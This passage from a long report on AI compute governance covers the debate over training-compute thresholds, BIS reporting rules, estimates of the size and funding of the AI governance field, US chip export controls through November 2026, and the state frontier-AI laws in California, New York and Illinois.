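Hooker's more damaging objection is that researchers can forecast a model's average error fairly well from its compute, but not when a particular ability, such as helping with a cyberattack, will appear. Many of the published relationships between compute and performance rest on fewer than 100 models. Without forecasts of particular abilities, nobody can show that 10^26 is a better threshold than 10^25. Heim and Koessler also acknowledge high uncertainty about where to set the threshold. They argue that the choice depends on how cautious a government wants to be, since 10^25 covers the frontier models of 2024 and 10^26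 covers only models beyond that frontier.

Both sides use the same estimate for improvements made after the main training run, which can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute. A model trained with 10^25 operations might therefore perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Hooker argues that this makes the original count misleading. Heim and Koessler answer that regulators can set the threshold with finished products in mind and leave a roughly tenfold margin. They also doubt that such improvements would let a model skip several generations. That assumption became harder to defend when developers began using far more compute to answer each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it.

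Hooker also found gaps in the definitions. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network for each token. If such a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion at a time, the 6ND estimate differs tenfold depending on which number the developer enters, and the laws didn't specify which to use. The biological threshold applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer might avoid it by keeping those sequences below half of the training data.

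That threshold had the weakest justification of the adopted figures. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, so the threshold hardly exempted small developers. According to Hooker, the protein model xTrimoPGLM had exceeded it by a factor of six but did not appear riskier than its predecessors. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds made sense in biology.

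Hooker proposed scrutinising the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures, rather than setting a fixed threshold. The EU's poverty threshold is similarly relative, at 60% of median income. A moving threshold would keep pace with the technology but lose much of compute's appeal as a measure, because developers couldn't know before training whether a model would rank high enough to be scrutinised. Its rank would depend on rivals' releases, and some measures on the index would require a finished model.

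Fixed thresholds need revision, but it isn't obvious whether they should be lowered because better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, or raised because cheaper chips bring more developers above them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, far more than the handful lawmakers had in mind.

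Much of the disagreement depends on what happens to a model above the threshold. Hooker's objections would be very serious for a law that banned or licensed models by their compute alone, but they matter less for a duty to register. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a badly placed registration threshold mainly creates some unnecessary paperwork, and that compute may be the only workable measure until governments can evaluate models well. On that view, the American order used its threshold sensibly, while the EU, which also requires developers to reduce risks, relies on the right to contest the presumption and on later guidance to keep its duties proportionate.

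### What companies reported

BIS also handled reporting under the order, relying on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. BIS later confirmed in the Federal Register (2024) that it had collected information through the survey. The answers were confidential, and BIS did not say how many companies had replied.

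In September 2024, BIS proposed making the reporting quarterly. A company would have to declare any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to start within six months. BIS would then send questions about security, ownership of the model, and safety tests, including tests of whether a model could copy itself or help someone make biological weapons. The company would have 30 days to answer.

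BIS kept the order's compute threshold for models but changed the definition of a cluster, raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and no longer requiring all the machines to be in one data centre. It also specified that a multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. It did not address mixtures of experts. A separate survey was to cover biological models.

The reporting burden would have been light. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work.

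BIS said the government needed the rule to learn whether American companies were developing models that defence manufacturers could use, and whether those models were reliable and secure. The government also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. The questions about self-copying and dangerous capabilities were close to those of AI safety researchers, but BIS asked them under a law written to keep the defence industry supplied. Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

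## 2022 to 2025: how large the research community became

When President Trump revoked the order, at least a few hundred people were working full-time on the policy side of AI safety, compared with perhaps 100 in 2022. One or two people compiled each figure from staff pages and databases, and a good part of the apparent growth comes from changes in whom they counted.

### The hundred people of 2022

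In December 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that the equivalent of 400 full-time workers were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, up from its earlier estimate of 300. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, said the revision was meant to improve the estimate and did not reflect a notable change in the number of researchers. The first estimate had taken three or four hours of work and the second about two days.

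The revision raised the total from 300 to 400 people but left the estimated number working on governance, strategy or advocacy at about 100. That was about a third of the original total and about a quarter of the revised one.

Hilton estimated the number in governance and strategy from three starting points:

| Starting point | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of organisations and their staff | 151 | 51 to 359 |
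| An earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, adjusted | 100 | 48 to 268 |
| Estimates by Stephen McAleese, adjusted | 81 | 36 to 193 |

The geometric mean of the three is about 107. For the whole field, including technical research, the 90% interval ran from 200 to 1,000.

Hilton left out people who were still training and people whose work affected AI risk only indirectly, for example by making war between great powers less likely. An export-control analyst mainly worried about China's army would presumably not have counted. Farquhar drew much the same boundary in 2017 and likewise overlooked work on trade and semiconductors.

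### From 100 to 500

McAleese's own 2022 estimate was also about 100 non-technical FTEs, covering policy, governance, advocacy and forecasting. His update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), put the number at about 500, alongside 600 technical researchers. For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what he called "an intuitive guess". His summary gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, but his table lists 45 organisations and 489 FTEs.

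Three government bodies set up in 2023 or 2024 employ 85 of those 489 people: 50 work at the European AI Office, 25 at the UK AI Security Institute and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Without them, the table contains 404 people. Including government staff is reasonable in a count of who works on AI safety, but the total then rises whenever a government hires people for that work, so nobody can use it to show that a research community grew and governments then followed.

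The table also undercounts researchers by leaving out RAND, CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), think tanks that all publish on compute policy. McAleese included ten policy staff each at OpenAI and DeepMind but none at Anthropic.

McAleese also changed how he treated some organisations between the two counts. His central estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge was four people in 2022 and 25 in 2025. A member of its staff pointed out that the centre works on a broad range of ethics and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of the 25 worked on matters specific to very advanced AI. McAleese agreed that he might have overestimated. A quarter of 25 is about six people, which would mean the centre had grown by about half since 2022 rather than sixfold.

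Even when an organisation publishes its staff numbers, the count depends on who is included. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). GovAI also supported 15 Research Scholars, who visit for a year, and ended the year with 40 full-time staff of all kinds. McAleese used 40, but 17 (the research team) or 32 (the team plus the scholars) would also be defensible.

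Growth from 100 to 500 in three years is about 71% a year, but McAleese reports roughly 30% a year. The rates differ because his graphs assume that every organisation had its 2025 staff from the year it was founded. DeepMind, for example, has ten policy staff in 2010, the year it started. Growth from those ten people to 489 in 2025 averages 30% a year, which may well be where his figure comes from. However, McAleese fitted a straight line to the data, and a straight line doesn't have a constant percentage growth rate.

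| Measure | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's two estimates, each made at the time | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| His 2025 table, projected back to 2022 | 294 | 489 | 18% |
| The same, without the three government bodies | 294 | 404 | 11% |
| Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" | 45 | over 300 | at least 88% |

The projection overstates the 2022 total, because organisations such as GovAI have grown since then. The original estimate probably understates it, since McAleese searched more widely in 2025 and found organisations that had existed for years. For example, AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, with 15 people each in the new table, date from 2017 and 2018. The true annual growth rate is therefore probably between 18% and 71%. If the 2025 method would have found 200 people in 2022, growth was about 35% a year.

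The Google Scholar figures provide little independent confirmation. Researchers choose their own tags, and more of them may use "AI governance" simply because the phrase has caught on. In 2022, McAleese found that only about eight of the 45 researchers worked outside the organisations already on his list.

### Researchers and advocates

In 2025, the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington advocacy group, used websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the people working on AI governance in the United States. He found 202.5 full-time-equivalent (FTE) researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He sorted people by job title and divided the time of managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out government employees, most professors, technical safety researchers and anyone who thought AI decisions should be left entirely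 to individual companies.

He also excluded the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research group that measures and forecasts trends in AI, and called this the conservative choice because it lowers the number of researchers. But he left out the ten people at his own organisation too, which was running out of money, and this raises the ratio of researchers to advocates. If all ten were advocates, including them would lower the ratio to 3.1.

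He kept the list of names semi-private, partly because some organisations prefer to present themselves as general think tanks. His total of about 258 is well above the roughly 150 at American organisations in McAleese's table, excluding Epoch and the government. A likely reason is that he included policy institutes that don't describe themselves as working on AI safety, but the published totals can't confirm this.

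He argued that the field had its proportions backwards. Support staff are worth more when the team they support is large. A full-time surveyor is a good hire on a building site with 1,000 workers, but it makes no sense for one of two workers to survey full-time. He ranked work in AI governance by its distance from a change in the rules. Legislators and regulators make the change, advocates persuade them, and drafters write the bills that advocates promote. Commentary on proposals comes next, then general theory. On this ranking, proposing compute monitoring or arguing about the right FLOP threshold is three steps removed, and it achieves nothing unless other people draft a bill, promote it and pass it.

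Some of his evidence came from his own meetings. In December 2024, people in at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked him for material to help explain what a data centre is. He concluded that sending more people to meet with Congress was a higher priority than writing more papers.

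Researchers do some advocacy themselves, but he calculated that if 200 of them spent a tenth of their time on it, at half the effectiveness of professionals, they would add the equivalent of only ten advocates, and the ratio would still be nearly three to one. When a reader who liked the argument doubted the exact ranking of jobs, he answered that the field's average distance from decisions mattered more than the number of steps.

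The history of compute policy is a more serious problem for his argument. Former CSET researchers took White House jobs before the chip controls, and RAND staff gave the White House recommendations for Biden's order. There is little sign in either case that outside advocates brought the idea to officials. He also thought that a policy's passage depends more on the news and the strength of the campaign than on its exact quality. He may be right, but the quality matters after the policy passes. The first chip rule took effect without difficulty, and Nvidia then designed the A800 to fall just outside its limits.

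However, both of those measures were executive actions, which a few well-placed officials could write. A law needs votes, and the veto of SB 1047 suggests that technical support from researchers isn't enough to get a bill signed. The case for more advocates is therefore much stronger for legislation than for rules like those BIS makes.

Parts of the field have moved in his direction. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* calls implementation "often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with good ideas", though it recommends taking a government job rather than lobbying. GovAI is trying out a fellowship track for people with experience in areas such as communications, advocacy and operations, because demand for staff who aren't researchers has grown.

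### How many work on compute

None of these counts separates compute governance from the rest of AI policy, so its share has to be estimated. GovAI's report describes 21 pieces of work from 2025 under six research themes, none of which is compute governance. Four of the 21 deal with compute in a broad sense: the forecast of how many models will exceed various training-compute thresholds, a study of inference scaling, a comparison of data-centre costs in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and work on export promotion. If staff time follows output, about a fifth of GovAI's researchers, or three to six people, worked on compute.

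| Organisation | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 3 | 6 | A fifth of 17 or 32 researchers |
| CSET | 2 | 8 | An assumed 10% to 40% of the 20 people in McAleese's table |
| Epoch AI | 0 | 20 | None or all of the 20 people in McAleese's table, depending on whether measuring trends counts as governance |
| RAND, CNAS and IAPS | 6 | 30 | An assumed 2 to 10 people each |
| Total | 11 | 64 | |

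The figures for RAND, CNAS and IAPS are guesses, and they make up about half of each total. The table also leaves out universities, companies, smaller think tanks and officials. A few dozen FTEs is a plausible central estimate, but the true number could easily be half or twice that.

The 2022 reading lists included about a dozen authors on compute policy, but that count doesn't show how much time each spent on the subject. Compute governance has probably grown since, but there's no good evidence that it grew as fast as AI governance in general. GovAI's four pieces in 2025 come from a single year at a single institution, so they can't show a trend in publications.

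GovAI did a great deal to establish compute governance as a subject but no longer lists it as a separate priority, and its plans suggest that it will grow in other areas. It hoped to enlarge its research team by 25% to 50% in 2026. The priorities it named were risk management, threat modelling, US policy and AI's economic effects, with new work on subjects such as military uses of AI and the automation of AI research. Compute may come up within several of these.

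### Money

Funding has grown faster than headcount. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million for AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $5 million. These add up to roughly $85 million, though this counts some money twice because Open Philanthropy also supported the Long-Term Future Fund. The FTX Future Fund made perhaps $32 million of AI safety grants that year before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt in November.

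The 2026 *AI safety funder bulletin* reports roughly how much funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. It lists Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 2 |
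| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | 8 |

Including the smaller funders, the totals are about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses. The Longview figure for 2026, for instance, comes from doubling the rise in a total on its website between the end of 2025 and June. Together, the funders in the bulletin employ about 109 people on AI safety grants, slightly more than the number thought to be doing all non-technical AI safety work in 2022.

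These amounts include technical research, and the bulletin gives no separate figure for governance. GovAI's accounts allow a rough estimate. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. That is just under $300,000 per staff member, including the cost of its fellows and a new London office's fit-out. If the 404 people outside government in McAleese's table cost as much, their organisations spent about $120 million a year, though many of them probably cost less.

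Some of the money is available specifically for compute governance. Tallinn's stated priorities include data-centre certification, off-switches and hardware-level controls on AI. CNAS, which is missing from McAleese's table, received more than $1 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025.

Some of the new money comes from OpenAI's foundation, which owns a large stake in the company and accounts for about 14% of the total expected for 2026. The foundation's AI work covers model safety, cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI's effects on young people, so little of its money may reach governance researchers. If it does, they will face a stronger conflict of interest than the one critics saw in Open Philanthropy's fellowships.

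### Whether the area is still neglected

80,000 Hours still considers AI safety neglected, but it now judges the size of the field relative to the size of the problem. In 2017 the claim rested on there being fewer than 100 people in AI safety. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published by 80,000 Hours, now estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks. It says McAleese's total of 1,100 is probably an undercount because it covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, gives the same estimate and calls it far fewer than the scale of the coming changes warrants.

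80,000 Hours compares the field with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees. The comparison isn't very informative, since a conservation charity needs many staff for practical work that has no equivalent in a think tank. It also doesn't show how many people would be enough. In 2023, a reader asked Hilton whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000.

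McAleese later suggested that a few thousand people might be the minimum. He compared AI safety with the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers, and the ITER fusion experiment, with about 2,000 engineers and scientists. He got these figures from ChatGPT. By that standard, the field may already have reached the minimum. But those projects had an agreed technical goal, whereas people in AI policy disagree about the goal, and there are paid advocates both for and against the same rules.

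Funders also say they want the field to grow quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* argues that money now is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. The funder encourages its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for talent, which suggests that experienced people are now scarcer than money. It doesn't fund all AI policy work, though, and accepts governance proposals only if they are likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks. EA Funds, launching a fund for transformative AI, says early-stage projects need "many more funders, evaluators, and organizations", but its opinion carries less weight because it was raising money for that purpose.

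Competition to enter the field appears to be growing. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before, and hosted 81 fellows, or about one for every 220 applications. About 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. If that holds for the 2025 group, the programme will have added nearly 50 people to the field. In 2019, 80,000 Hours saw room for hundreds of people in Washington. It now recommends working in state governments, partly because the field there is "less saturated" than in Washington.

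These two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a field can turn away thousands of beginners and still lack people who could run a research team or advise a minister. The field now has the jobs and training programmes it lacked in 2017, but the supply of senior people will lag several years behind the supply of fellows.

The headcounts also don't measure how many people work against the field's policy goals. McAleese's table includes the policy staff of OpenAI and DeepMind, although companies may oppose the rules that other people in the table want. None of the counts covers lobbyists for AI developers, chipmakers and cloud providers. Government staff are also hard to classify. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), governments are investing in their own AI capacity, including talent, and US states passed a record number of AI bills while federal policy moved towards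 deregulation. Many of the officials involved work on AI policy but not on catastrophic risk, and some are removing rules that people in the field helped to write.

The value of one more supporter of a rule depends on how many people oppose it as well as how many already support it. Suppose the chance that a rule is adopted equals the supporters' share of everyone working for or against it. With 100 supporters and 1,000 opponents, one more supporter adds about 0.08 percentage points. If the supporters grow to 500 and the opponents stay at 1,000, one more adds 0.04 points, about half as much. If the opponents also grow fivefold, one more adds 0.017 points, a fifth of the original figure. The numbers are invented, but they show why the growth of industry lobbying matters as much as its size, and why a fivefold rise in researchers could mean anything from a mild to a severe fall in the value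 of one more.

Greater tractability could make up for even a severe fall in neglectedness if one more person's work is now about five times as likely to affect a decision as it was in 2022. That is plausible for regulation of the largest models. In 2022, no law had a compute threshold. Since then, Anderljung has served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for the most capable models, and GovAI has reported a growing number of requests for advice from governments and AI companies.

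A few dozen people work on compute governance. The field's small size is a weaker reason to join them than governments' heavy reliance on chip controls and compute thresholds, and the shortage of people who understand both the hardware and the law well enough to find the next loophole before Nvidia's engineers do.

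## 2025 and 2026: chip controls and thresholds are revised

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to almost any country. Eighteen close allies could still buy them freely, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained cut off. Most other countries each got a quota for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million TPP (total processing performance, the measure used in the 2023 chip rule). That is roughly 50,000 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. Small orders and specially approved data centres did not count towards the quota.

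BIS also put an export control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Companies would need a licence to send the weights of a closed model to most countries if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. This was the first American rule to combine export controls with a training-compute threshold.

The case for a worldwide rule was that Chinese companies can use chips outside China, by renting them or buying them from smugglers there. Opposition came mainly from the chip industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on IFR* (2025) called the approach "poorly calibrated, uninformed by accurate data, market realities, and industry expertise". BIS had promised to address only the starkest risks at the frontier and leave most AI technology alone. The association replied that the rule covered a vast array of mainstream products, including consumer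 products and older chips, regardless of the buyer's purpose or how few they bought.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS also promised to rescind the rule formally and issue a replacement. The formal rescission and the replacement both took 18 months.

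During that time the Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations, and companies had to guess which parts of it mattered. The law firm Pillsbury described them as making "risk-based decisions" about compliance. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, whether a press release suspending a regulation is itself a rule that Congress must have a chance to review. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) noted.

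One of the doubts was whether the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence for advanced chips. Companies headquartered in China had needed one since November 2023, wherever they wanted to use the chips, but the Diffusion Rule had rewritten that part of the regulations. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian data centre.

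### The H20 and the H200

The Trump administration changed its mind about direct sales to China several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2023 limits, now needed a licence. The requirement applied to any chip with the H20's memory speed or interconnect speed, neither of which the 2023 formula had covered. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

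On 30 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on listed companies to certain affiliates they own. Six weeks later, after a trade truce between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for a 25% share of the revenue. This was a much bigger concession, because the H200 has about the same processing score as the H100, more than three times the 2023 limit of 4,800 and nearly seven times the H20's score. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, put the decision into effect. BIS would now consider applications for the H200 and equivalent or weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming it would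 refuse them. Exporters had to have the chips tested in the United States, and could send China at most half as many of a given chip as they supplied to American customers.

The argument for selling H200s to China was that Chinese developers would otherwise buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. CSET had made the same argument in 2019 and 2020, when it advised against broad controls on AI chips and in favour of strict ones on chipmaking equipment. In that respect, the H200 decision was closer to CSET's advice than the October 2022 rule had been. But CSET had wanted to keep China dependent so that the United States could use the leverage later, not so that it could collect a share of the revenue.

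By late November 2026, the policy had changed again, and Nvidia's shipments of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, had halted. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, quotes Chinese analysts who expected a long halt to speed up the move to domestic chips. One said that chips from Huawei and Cambricon could already handle many of the tasks involved in running a finished model. The article appeared in the Global Times, which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and the party would like American controls to look futile. The article is therefore more credible where it quotes Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, admitting that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck. CSET had wanted to control those machines first.

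### Renting chips abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the replacement for the Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order had changed the official term.

The most important change concerns renting chips. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that export controls therefore did not stop a data centre from renting chips to a customer who could not lawfully have bought them. Anderljung and Carlier had pointed out this gap in their 2021 list of research questions.

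BIS has now narrowed the gap by controlling the chips, while keeping its position that renting is not an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is. BIS will review applications case by case.

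According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. If a data centre in Malaysia owns 5,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, the rented chips total 15.8 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. If it rents out only 700, the total is 11.1 million and the new control on renting does not apply.

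The limit is low for anyone who wants to train a leading model. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second:

10^25 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 1.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 154 days

That assumes the chips run at full speed. At a third of full speed, a customer just under the limit would need about 15 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, and almost 13 years to reach 10^26. The same chips could serve a finished model to many users, so the rule restricts the training of frontier models much more than their use.

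A customer could try to get round the limit by renting 700 chips from each of ten data centres. BIS partly addressed this by adding up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as if they were one. If the ten sites have separate owners and no such links, the limit seems to apply to each one separately. Training one large model across them would be slow and awkward, but running copies of a finished model would be easy. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting to BIS on both the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

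Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". A data centre that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence if it later rents enough of them to Chinese customers. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less of a threat. The exemption could be hard to apply, since the same chips can run a recommender one week and train a language model the next.

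The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. BIS can add countries to the list, and it threatens import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have chips made abroad. BIS presumes that an advanced processor made by a contract factory is a restricted data-centre chip unless someone shows otherwise, and there are now fewer ways to do so.

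BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule at the same time, including the country quotas and the control on model weights.

| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New licence requirement for chips | Almost every country | Five more countries |
| Quotas | 790 million TPP for most countries | None |
| Renting to Chinese companies | No general limit | Licence above 12 million TPP |
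| Model weights | Licence for closed models at 10^26 operations or more | None |
| Enforcement | None | From 19 November 2026 |

The new rule covers far fewer countries but is stricter on renting. Whether it does more than the Diffusion Rule would have done depends heavily on whether BIS can identify a data centre's real customers.

The delay was harmful whichever rule was better. Commerce did not complete a replacement for the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, and in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. The operators of those data centres had reason to think that renting was legal. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about whether these earlier arrangements were legal "contestable", so part of the dispute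 may end up in court.

### Who wrote the rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies seldom disclaim authorship of their own rules, and Reuters took the statement as a sign of a dispute inside the administration.

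The dispute was partly about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. It was under scrutiny for possibly diverting some of them to China, though it says it complies with all export rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but Commerce, which was in charge, had not. Days before the rule came out, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of an affair with a woman who worked at Megaspeed. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Nvidia and Huang had been key drivers of the argument for selling chips to China, and that the revelations had cast doubt on it.

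Congress had been pressing for the same change. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend chip controls to cloud access. The administration therefore already had a developed proposal when the scandal made action urgent.

The press release does not mention researchers, and there is no public account of who chose 12 million TPP. The idea does have precedents in research, including Anderljung and Carlier's remark, Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal for customer identity checks, and Heim's point that cloud providers can count the chips each customer uses. The new rule relies on both customer identities and chip counts. This similarity does not show that the research influenced the rule, because trade lawyers, congressional staff and Nvidia's critics had also had years to notice the same gap.

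The former CSET staff had left the White House by the end of January 2025, so the period that followed offers a rough test of how much they had mattered to chip policy. It is only rough because far more than a few advisers changed that month. Over the next year the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, let Nvidia sell the H20 and then approved the H200, which suggests that the earlier officials had pushed the controls further than rivalry with China alone would have. But the administration also banned the H20 for three months, and in November 2026 it closed a gap that Biden's officials had left open. Rivalry seems to be enough to produce new controls from time to time, but it has been much less reliable at keeping them in place when there was a trade deal to make.

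### Thresholds move to the states

The federal training-compute threshold ended sooner than the chip rules. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it, which ended the duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the administration wanted both to deregulate AI nationally and to stop the states from regulating it.

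The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, including the stricter ones for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's power to fine providers was due to begin in August 2026. The United States had no such threshold in force for the rest of 2025.

American thresholds returned through state law. Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and Center Forward (2026) lists its main duties as publishing risk assessments and safety disclosures, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 (Shumaker, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*), and the state overhauled it in 2026 along the lines of California's law. The Illinois bill, SB 315, closely mirrors both, according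 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois's governor signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but many of its duties start only in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

| Law | Compute test | Revenue test for the heaviest duties | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Providers can contest the presumption of risk |
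| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year | First of the three state laws |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year | Oversight office; exemption for academic research |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year | Annual audit by an independent third party |

Two law firms describe New York's law differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that a model must have cost more than $100 million in computing to be covered. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives the same 10^26 definition for all three states and mentions no cost test. Skadden was probably describing the New York act before its overhaul.

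The state laws use the two tests in sequence. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and has some duties. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), all three laws use the revenue test. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have only the duties of a frontier developer, while a company with $5 billion in revenue whose largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations would have none.

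Researchers' influence is easier to trace in SB 53 than in the November chip rule. After his 2024 veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their California Report on Frontier AI Policy came out three months before he signed SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, traces the law's basic approach to that report. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence so that public bodies can check it. Two of the study's writers worked at GovAI, and another, Michael Chen, had since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

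The laws require much less than many safety researchers wanted, which may be why they passed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a conservative think tank usually wary of regulation, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state laws on frontier AI.

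Three legislatures have now copied the 10^26 figure, although the order that introduced it is no longer in force and nobody had justified the number well in 2023. Illinois even uses the order's wording, "integer or floating-point operations".

### What the state laws missed

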